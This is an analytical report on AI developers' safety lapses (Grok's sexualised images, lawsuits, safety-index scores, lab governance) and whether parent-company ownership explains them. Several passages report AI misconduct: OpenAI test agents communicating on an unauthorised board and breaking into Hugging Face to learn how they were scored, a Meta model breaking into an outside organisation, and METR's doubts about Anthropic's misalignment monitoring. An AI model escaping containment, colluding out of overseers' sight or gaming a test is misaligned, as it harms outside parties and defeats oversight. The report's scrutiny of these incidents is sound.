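| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January, after xAI agreed to remove certain tools |
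| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Unclear |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded that xAI stop | Unclear |
| European Commission | Opened a formal investigation on 26 January | Still open |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Examined Grok's image generation | Found in June that it had violated privacy law |

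The three national blocks produced results fastest, though they also cut off people who used Grok for ordinary purposes. Canada's is the only finding in the table that xAI broke the law. California's demand reflects a prosecutor's view of the law rather than a court's. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, the state's lawyers assert that the conduct violates several civil and criminal statutes, including those on sexual images of minors.

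More than 30 other state and territorial attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, says they asked how xAI would stop Grok from making such images, delete the existing ones and act against the users responsible. They also wanted every X user to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content. That demand went further than anything X had announced, because it would have given control to the people in the photographs.

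The European case has been the slowest of the major cases whose status is known. Vergnolle calls it a test of whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, when the Commission had still not decided whether X had broken the older Digital Services Act. The ban makes it clearer that such tools are illegal, but it will also depend on regulators acting quickly. The French criminal investigation into X also covers the sexual deepfakes.

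### One owner for the model and the network

Several companies can usually stop this kind of abuse. One makes the image tool, another hosts the pictures, and a social network can block links to them and ban the people who share them. But xAI and X had merged, so the same company made the images, published them and wrote the rules on what to take down.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI, Grok's developer, over sexualised images of her. Bloomberg's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her allegation that Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood. She says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be taken down, but that xAI did not remove them.

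CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told Conger and colleagues that undressing tools had existed before Grok, but never with this distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Conger and colleagues noted that one of the largest forums for fake sexual material hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more sexualised images than that on an average day of the surge, although the numbers are not directly comparable because a video takes more work to make than a picture.

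Common ownership also made the problem easier to stop. An independent social network would have had to block another company's product or negotiate with its maker, whereas Musk's companies could change the model, the account and the moderation rules together. The drop in images after 8 January confirms that they could do this, but they chose to act on X first and leave the app and website largely open.

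Outsiders provided only weak checks. Engadget reported that Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores in January even though their policies prohibit such apps. Researchers depend on X for access to its data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch on the wider problem of such images. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when CCDH published its count.

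SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, after the surge, so it can't have caused the original failure. However, it owned xAI when WIRED found the remaining images in June.

### Did xAI weaken safeguards to attract users?

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity.

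The best evidence Rankin describes is xAI's published system prompt. In it, according to Virginia, xAI told Grok to assume good intent, placed few restrictions on sexual content and said that certain words suggesting youth did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Outsiders can check this wording, unlike most of what happens inside xAI. Telling Grok to give users the benefit of the doubt about age was a poor choice because the tool alters strangers' photographs.

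That is evidence that the safeguards were weak, but not that xAI removed stronger ones. Virginia also says that the companies "declined to implement" their competitors' protections, and that xAI marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer questions other chatbots refused. If so, there may have been few protections to remove. To prove that the rules were loosened, the state would need an earlier, stricter version and a record of who changed it. Both lawsuits draw heavily on press reports, so their agreement with those reports is not independent confirmation.

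The commercial motive is plausible. On 6 January, during the surge, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. He did not mention the images or say what had caused the increase. The move to paid access two days later let X earn money from the feature but also reduced its use, which a company interested only in traffic would have avoided.

xAI says that Grok's protections are designed to refuse requests for explicit images of minors or real people, and that it keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. This rejects the idea that weak protection was deliberate. It doesn't explain why xAI released a public editing tool without stronger limits on altering photographs of real people. xAI had only a small safety team at the time, which might explain some of the failure without any plan to profit from it.

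### New Mexico's lawsuit

On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, in a state court in Santa Fe. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) carries the Anadolu news agency's account, though the headline mistakenly says Mexico instead of New Mexico. The state alleges that the defendants released Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. It also alleges that they failed to verify ages and trained Grok on children's data and photographs from X.

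Employees and others allegedly told xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, sometimes without a user asking for them. Managers "dismissed or ignored" these warnings, according to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the state's 83-page complaint. If the state proves this, xAI could hardly blame the images entirely on people who broke its rules.

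MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) says the warnings went back years, but the state's press release gives no dates, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). A specific warning before December 2025 would mean that xAI launched the editing feature knowing the risk, while one in January would show only that it reacted too slowly. Devin Kim, the former engineer suing xAI, says he gave warnings before December 2025, but the ones reported from his complaint concerned discrimination and weapons.

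New Mexico is seeking a permanent injunction, the profits from the alleged conduct and $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans. If the court counted one violation per image, 50 images would bring a penalty of $250,000. In the state's case against Meta under the same law, jurors counted affected users instead and reached a penalty of $375 million.

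No court has tested any of these allegations, and Bot Mutiny found no answer from the defendants as of 3 December.

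## How independent developers compare

All seven cases come from developers that belong to larger companies or groups, so they can't show whether independent developers do better. The broadest comparison is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute last published in July 2026. Among American companies, the two independent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored far higher than the three with parents. Across all nine companies in the index, there is almost no difference between independent developers and those with parents. Anthropic and OpenAI have also had serious lapses.

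### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outside testers get access to a model before release. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public evidence until 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

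The institute converts letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Google DeepMind's letter grades give:

(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.7 + 2.7) / 6 = 1.95

Its published score is 2.01, probably because the institute averages the grades before rounding them to letters. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed or how large a gap between two companies' scores must be to be meaningful.

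| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Google DeepMind matched OpenAI in three domains and trailed it by a third of a grade in the others. The large gaps are between these two companies and Meta, and between Meta and xAI. None of the companies did well on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

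### Scores since July 2025

In the table, a parent-owned developer is part of a company or group with other large businesses, and an independent one is not.

| Company | Ownership | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent-owned | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Parent-owned | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
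| Z.ai (China, formerly Zhipu AI) | Independent | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Parent-owned | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Parent-owned | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Independent | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | Independent | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

The top three have kept the same order throughout. Only Meta, which had begun publishing long safety reports, improved between the last two editions.

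xAI's score fell later than one might expect. The Future of Life Institute finished its July 2025 grading before xAI released Grok 4. The December edition, for which the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 8 November, therefore came after both the antisemitic posts and the missing safety report, yet xAI lost only 0.06 points. By then it had published a safety framework and several model cards, which may have made up for some of the damage. The steep fall came in 2026, after Grok's sexualised images.

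Small changes in score between editions mean little, because the institute has changed both the indicators and the reviewers. The first of these editions had 33 indicators, and the latest has two new ones, on safety incidents and military use. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in one edition and fell by more than half in the next, although the company had no published safety framework at any point. Some of that change probably came from the grading.

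### What the averages show

| Companies compared | Parent-owned average | Independent average |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| The five American companies | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| The four others | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| All nine, with DeepSeek counted as parent-owned | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| All nine, with xAI counted as independent | 1.40 | 1.21 |

How independent developers compare with parent-owned ones depends on the sample, because the independents are at both ends of the ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second, and DeepSeek and Mistral come last. In the full sample, these high and low scores nearly cancel out. Outside the United States, the only parent-owned developer, Alibaba Cloud, scored higher than the average independent.

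One good argument for comparing only the American companies is that they face the same laws and much the same press and political pressure, so they differ in fewer ways besides ownership. The reviewers also looked for things common in American corporate life, such as published safety frameworks. Chinese companies answer to binding national rules and have less reason to write voluntary frameworks. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this problem, but the guide may not have removed it.

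But this leaves only two independents, and they are closely related, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Mistral, which is also independent and works under the EU's AI Act, came last, which is a reason not to generalise from those two.

The overall gap of 0.11 points is no evidence that ownership matters, because a gap that large could easily arise by chance among only nine companies. There are 126 ways to label four of the nine "parent-owned". In 57 of them, or 45%, the four labelled companies would trail the others by at least as much as the real ones do.

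The American gap is more impressive, at 1.14 points, with the two independents in the top two places. However, two companies can be chosen from five in only ten ways, so even this ranking, the most extreme possible, would occur by chance one time in ten.

The labels are also open to dispute. DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which shares its founder and has funded its research. If High-Flyer counts as a parent, the overall gap rises from 0.11 points to 0.47. xAI is harder to classify because SpaceX owned it by the time the reviewers graded it, but the flood of sexualised images came before the purchase, when xAI and the social network X were two halves of one group. Counting xAI as independent would reverse the overall result and cut the American gap to 0.20 points. Much of the apparent advantage of independent American companies therefore comes from xAI's very low score.

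### Weaknesses of the index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. Only 2 of the 37 indicators reward companies for agreeing with the institute. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The other covers whether a company's leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risks, which probably helps Anthropic. A pessimistic panel might well mark every company down without changing the ranking.

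A bigger problem is that the grades reward disclosure. The institute says that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A developer with strong safeguards and a thin public record would get a worse grade than it deserves.

xAI did not return the survey in 2026, for the first time since the index began. That cost it directly, because answering the survey is itself an indicator, and indirectly, because other companies used their answers to describe policies they had not published. But the missing survey can't explain xAI's F for current harms, where reviewers cited Grok's sexualised images of people, including minors. Had xAI kept its December score of 1.17, the American parent-owned average would have been 1.50, still almost a full point below the independents. Across all nine companies, though, the parent-owned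 developers would have come out slightly ahead, at 1.34 against 1.32.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. But Mistral should still publish a safety framework, as Meta did while it was still releasing the Llama models openly.

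The cut-off date helped OpenAI's score of 2.28. Reviewers received the evidence on 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so the score leaves out what may be OpenAI's most serious safety failure.

### Other ratings

Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies and has no connection with the institute. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Ten of these concern risks and safeguards, including whether the developer published its risk tests at release and named any outside testers.

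| Developer and model | Average over 15 topics | Risk and safeguard indicators met, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 52% | 7 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 38% | 7 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 40% | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 37% | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 17% | 0 |

The gap between independent and parent-owned American developers is even clearer on risks and safeguards than in the AI Safety Index. It is weaker on transparency in general, where Google scores slightly higher than OpenAI. The gap disappears again across all 13 companies, with the six parent-owned developers averaging 43% and the seven independents 42%. This near-tie is due to IBM, which disclosed far more than any other company. Without IBM, the parent-owned average falls to 33%.

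Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives xAI 14 points out of 100 overall, tied for last place. Neither xAI nor Anthropic sent Stanford a report, so the researchers compiled the evidence for both. Anthropic still got the highest score of the five, which suggests that a company with a good public record can ignore a questionnaire with little penalty.

Stanford's results only partly confirm this, since they too measure disclosure. They also cover models from spring 2025, when most of the failures to publish safety reports on time occurred. Meta's newer reports would probably raise its score.

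The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, measures how models behave, so a company can't improve its score by writing a better policy. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. One of the five tests checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

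The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis has left sexual images made without consent and malicious use of software tools for a later version, so a company could score well despite failures like Grok's image editing. The testers also ran open-weight models without added safety filters but tested closed models through their makers' own services. This reflects what an attacker would face, but it makes the index a poor guide to how carefully each company works.

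Other tests of behaviour mostly agree with the ranking of American companies. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while getting such help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost under $300 each. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first for safety and Gemini 3 Pro behind other leading models. The Anti-Defamation League's antisemitism tests put the five American companies in the same order as the AI Safety Index.

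More recent models show a similar difference. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan is not fully independent of OpenAI, because its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

These results make it unlikely that Anthropic and OpenAI lead only because they publish more. But they provide little evidence about independent developers elsewhere. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of AI agents. DeepSeek and Mistral, both independent, release such models, and so does Alibaba.

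### Lapses at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, as Google had done with Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks earlier. Google eventually published a card for its model, but OpenAI told TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That reason is plausible, since OpenAI already offered reasoning models that were stronger on hard problems. But it also shows that the voluntary commitments leave each company free to decide which of its models they cover.

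A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the next month, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

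OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. No court has ruled on the claim, but OpenAI did fail to contain its agents, and the failure harmed an outside organisation. None of the seven cases at Google, Meta and xAI involved a loss of control on this scale, though Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into an outside organisation's systems during a test that summer.

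OpenAI has also been slow to involve outsiders. It told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model finished only after a period of "broad internal use". That is better for the public than giving the UK AI Security Institute access after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can do damage before its release, so testing before internal use matters too.

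### Lapses at Anthropic

Anthropic had promised to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, it replaced this promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

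The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The argument against it is that nobody will stop if every developer waits for the others, and that a pledge offers little protection if it applies only when it is easy to keep. Developers have weakened their pledges regardless of who owns them. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done so as well. xAI had less to weaken because its framework already let it release a model that exceeded its limits.

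METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

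METR's review is a damaging assessment of Anthropic, which has the highest score in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting outsiders see unflattering evidence and accepting public criticism. In July the index's reviewers had complained that Anthropic had no independent audit. METR's review is a step towards one, though it covers only one part of one report.

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's model. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have also sought defence work.

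### Governance and lawsuits

The two independents, OpenAI and Anthropic, have unusual structures meant to limit commercial pressure. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of Anthropic's board. They are also the only two of the nine companies with a published whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published its policy only after the press revealed restrictive non-disparagement clauses, according to the Future of Life Institute.

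The structures have not made the two companies equally accountable. Anthropic got a B for governance and has a named officer responsible for its safety framework. OpenAI got a C, just above Google DeepMind's C-, and the reviewers found that neither company's record on whistleblowing matched its policy. In their comments on safety frameworks, they also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal safety advisers. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

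Harm to users is not clearly linked to ownership either. OpenAI and Google both face wrongful-death lawsuits from families who say that chatbots encouraged or affirmed a relative's self-harm. In the best-known case against OpenAI, the family of Adam Raine alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. The suits involving Google concern its Gemini chatbot and Character.ai, a separate company with close ties to Google. The Character.ai cases are weaker evidence about Google's practices because Google did not run that chatbot. These are allegations, and the number of suits is a poor measure of relative danger because the products have different numbers of users. The index's reviewers gave both OpenAI and Google a C for current harms.

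## Do parent-company ties explain the lapses?

Ties to a parent company help explain a lapse if the same lab, facing the same rivals, would have been less likely to commit it without a parent. By that standard, they explain little about the late and missing safety reports. They explain more about Grok's failures on X, a social network in the same corporate group that spread the chatbot's output. But Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X before they merged, and his control may have mattered more than the corporate structure.

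"Explains" is a matter of degree. Let p₁ be the chance of a lapse at a lab with a parent and p₀ the chance at an otherwise identical lab without one. The share of lapses that the parent accounts for is then:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a lab with a parent company published reports late after 60% of its launches, and an otherwise identical independent lab did so after 40%, the parent would account for a third of the first lab's late reports. Nobody can observe that identical lab, so the best substitutes are a lab whose ownership changed, a differently owned lab that did the same thing, and documents that record who made a decision. Little research seems to measure how corporate structure affects AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from journalism and court files.

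### How a parent could help or harm

Suppose a lab must choose between releasing a model now and waiting for more safety work. Releasing now pays if

V > p × L

where V is the value of not waiting, p is the added chance of a serious failure, and L is what that failure would cost the company. A parent has a brand and other businesses to protect, which raises L. Its cash lets the lab survive a late launch, which lowers V. But V goes up again if the parent needs the model for its search engine or cloud business, and L goes down if income from elsewhere cushions the loss of trust. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a parent makes a lab more careful.

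Google's history supports both sides. Before ChatGPT, its brand made it cautious. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. Google's size may have slowed it down too. In Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, four people familiar with Gemini's development blame bureaucracy for Google's releases coming more slowly than those of nimbler rivals. This is the best evidence that being part of a large company slows a lab in the race to release models. But a slow company isn't necessarily careful, since it can lose months to internal disagreements and then hurry its safety work to catch up.

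A parent company's money should ease the pressure on a lab. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes DeepMind's sale to Google as giving it a parent that "prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic lack. In Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, says that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well in AI without it.

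Google's handling of Gemini 3.5 Pro partly supports this. The company missed its June and July release dates and held the model back. According to Cai, it did so because the model trailed rivals in areas such as coding, so the delay shows that Google was able to wait, but not that it would wait for safety reasons. Google's money also didn't remove the pressure on its staff. One engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" because of the feeling that the lab had to catch up.

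A large parent can also supply compliance staff on a scale few start-ups could match. In 2024 Google moved some of its responsible-AI teams into Google DeepMind and others into a central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. But a year later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Meta's case is worse, because its legal staff and chief ethicist had reportedly approved the chatbot rules. Such staff are a safeguard only if they use good judgement and can stop decisions they disagree with.

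The evidence that legal exposure changes behaviour is stronger. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters ten days before a child-safety trial, and its safety framework closely follows California's new law. Because Grok is on X, it also came under the EU's rules for very large platforms. In each case, though, the legal pressure either took effect after the harm or did not prevent it.

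A parent company's income could plausibly soften the effect of lost trust on its lab, but this is hard to test. Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5% on the day Google DeepMind changed its leadership, so investors do pay attention to the lab. But they were reacting to news about executives and delayed models, and there is no comparable evidence of how they respond to a missing safety report.

### DeepMind's attempt to govern itself

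DeepMind's founders foresaw the problem of a lab without a board or charter of its own. Before Google bought the company in 2014, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, says the agreement gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

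In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away from Google. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that one company should not control such powerful technology. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* says the talks lasted two years, but if the plan dates from 2017 or earlier, that can only be their final stretch.

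Winning the structure DeepMind's founders wanted probably would not have changed the Gemini 2.5 Pro release. The ethics agreement dealt with AGI, and nothing public suggests that it covered safety reports for ordinary products. OpenAI has roughly the structure the founders wanted, and it still released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A charter would have given someone at DeepMind the right to delay a launch, but that person might not have used it.

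Google DeepMind has since become even less separate from its parent company. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now runs it. He is a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the lab no longer has its own chief executive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. Google is also moving several non-technical teams from the lab into its corporate structure.

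Cai calls this a "further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy". Google disputes that, saying the lab will keep separate leadership and research freedom. Citing two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, Albergotti reports that nobody forced him out (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, 2026). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but also that they must work with "absolute intention and velocity".

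The reshuffle came more than 16 months after the Gemini 2.5 Pro release, so it can't have caused that lapse, but it could matter for later ones. Kavukcuoglu, who decides whether a model is ready, is now also responsible for putting Gemini into the Google products that are waiting for it.

### Sergey Brin's memo

The clearest sign of pressure from above came in February 2025, weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brin wrote to Gemini staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that they would have to "turbocharge" their efforts. He recommended working 60 hours a week and being in the office at least every weekday. PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* (2025) reports that he also complained that Google's AI products were "overrun with filters and punts" and told staff to stop building "nanny products". Pichai had already told employees in late 2024 that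 the company needed to move faster.

At the Paris AI summit that month, by contrast, Hassabis warned that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe, as Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports. His warning does not by itself show that the lab wanted caution and the parent company overruled it.

The evidence doesn't show that Brin's memo caused the lapses. Brin had a seat on Alphabet's board but no executive post, and Fortune notes that his memo did not change Google's official office policy. None of the published passages mentions safety reports. If his complaint about filters had led Google to loosen Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model might have broken Google's content rules more often, but by Google's figures it broke them less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is weak evidence that the memo had no effect, because much of the training was probably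 finished before Brin wrote it. Hassabis also seems to have welcomed the founders' return to daily work, which he called "fantastic", according to Fortune (2026).

Later reporting makes Brin's influence easier to believe. Cai reports that he urged hundreds of Google DeepMind employees to move faster in April 2026, and that he has pushed the company to put resources into AI that can improve itself. So an owner can steer a lab without an executive title. Tying Brin or Pichai to the missing report would require more specific evidence, such as a launch date that Google had set over the objections of staff who wanted to finish it.

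### The seven cases

| Case | Known link to the parent or group | Probable effect of separating the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report | Google's leaders pressed the lab to speed up | Small |
| Llama 4's leaderboard score | None documented | None, or slightly worse |
| Llama 4's thin safety report | None documented | Small |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Meta's apps gave the chatbots an audience of teenagers | Fewer children exposed, perhaps under the same rules |
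| Grok's antisemitic posts | X supplied the threads and published the replies | Less harm in public, same weak model |
| Grok 4's missing report | None documented | None |
| Grok's sexualised images | X supplied photographs, published the results and moderated them | Far fewer images, if X had also had a different owner |

The reporting failures are the easiest lapses to test, and ownership explains them poorly. Google and OpenAI made the same omission in the spring of 2025, though only Google had a parent company. Meta's reports improved under the same parent. xAI was already releasing models without safety reports before it joined X, so the merger can't have started the practice. Its record stayed mixed after SpaceX bought it.

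An independent lab might have been even more tempted to do what Meta did with its Llama 4 leaderboard entry. Meta could fund its lab from advertising whatever LMArena's voters thought, while a start-up may need a high ranking to attract investors. Yann LeCun said the affair left Mark Zuckerberg "really upset", which doesn't support the idea that Meta's management ordered it, though Zuckerberg might have been upset mainly because outsiders had noticed.

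It is harder to tell whether parent-company ties explain Meta's chatbot rules. Instagram and WhatsApp put the chatbots in front of teenagers who had joined to talk to their friends, and a separate lab would have had to find those users itself. But a company doesn't need a social network to build companion chatbots that may harm young people. Lawsuits against Character.ai allege that its chatbots did so. The court documents suggest that Meta's rules came from Zuckerberg's wishes rather than a request from the advertising business.

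X's role in the Grok failures is much better documented. Without X, xAI could still have run the same model with the same careless instructions in a private chatbot. Some users would have received antisemitic replies and shared screenshots, but Grok would not have posted those replies itself in other people's conversations.

None of this required the merger of xAI and X, however. Grok was already taking in text from X in February 2025, when the two were still separate companies. They could cooperate closely because Musk owned both, so legally separating them while he kept control would probably have changed little.

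If X had had different owners, its managers might have insisted on a hate-speech filter before letting another company's chatbot post automatically, and might have suspended the account when it praised Hitler. They would have had even more reason to act over the sexualised images, which harmed X's own users, and no sister company's product to protect, though they might also have tolerated the images for the traffic. Grok's app and website would still have made such images in private. Shared ownership explains how the abuse became so large and so public better than it explains why xAI's safeguards were weak.

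### A controlling founder is a different cause

Lapses could come from a corporate parent, whose other businesses may have interests that conflict with safety, or from a controlling founder, whom the directors can't easily overrule. Meta and xAI have both, which makes the two causes easy to confuse, but until March 2025 xAI had a controlling founder, Musk, and no parent.

A charter for Meta's AI lab would address the parent company's influence, but only a change in voting rights would address Zuckerberg's. If Meta made the lab a separate company and gave Zuckerberg most of the votes, the lab would no longer share a company with an advertising business, but the person who, according to employees, rejected parental controls would still be in charge. If Zuckerberg instead gave up control of Meta and the lab stayed where it was, the company would still profit when people spent more time on its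 apps, but its board could replace a chief executive who ignored warnings about children.

Google is a useful comparison because it has a parent's commercial interests without a founder as chief executive. Its founders still have influence, as Brin's memo shows, but Pichai runs the company. Google's lapse was also milder than the worst ones at Meta and xAI. The AI Safety Index fits this pattern, since Meta and xAI rank lowest of the five American companies. But that result is as likely to happen by chance as the two independents ranking highest, so the index isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

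The cases suggest that founders' influence explains the lapses better than parent-company ties do, at least for harmful output. Meta employees' messages name Zuckerberg, and Musk publicly complained about Grok's politics before xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Neither piece of evidence depends on there being a parent company.

### Rival explanations

Competition best explains when the reporting lapses happened. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta released Llama 4 and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 within about three weeks of each other, all with missing or thin safety information. Competitive pressure had been building since the release of ChatGPT. In a biography of Hassabis quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Five months after that, Hassabis told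 Mallaby, "This is wartime." So the head of the lab felt the pressure himself, without Google needing to impose it.

According to the same post, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. If that is right, the race that drew in Google began between two companies, neither of which had a parent company.

Competition and ownership partly overlap, because a parent company can pass competitive pressure on to its AI lab. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business as well as its research reputation, and Google declared a "code red" in response. But competition doesn't explain why Anthropic, in the same market, reported so much more than xAI, or why Meta's rules gave an eight-year-old as an example in a passage about children's attractiveness.

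Weak laws let companies publish late without penalty, and new laws best explain Meta's and xAI's fuller frameworks. The law explains less well why American companies behaved so differently from one another when the same laws applied to all of them.

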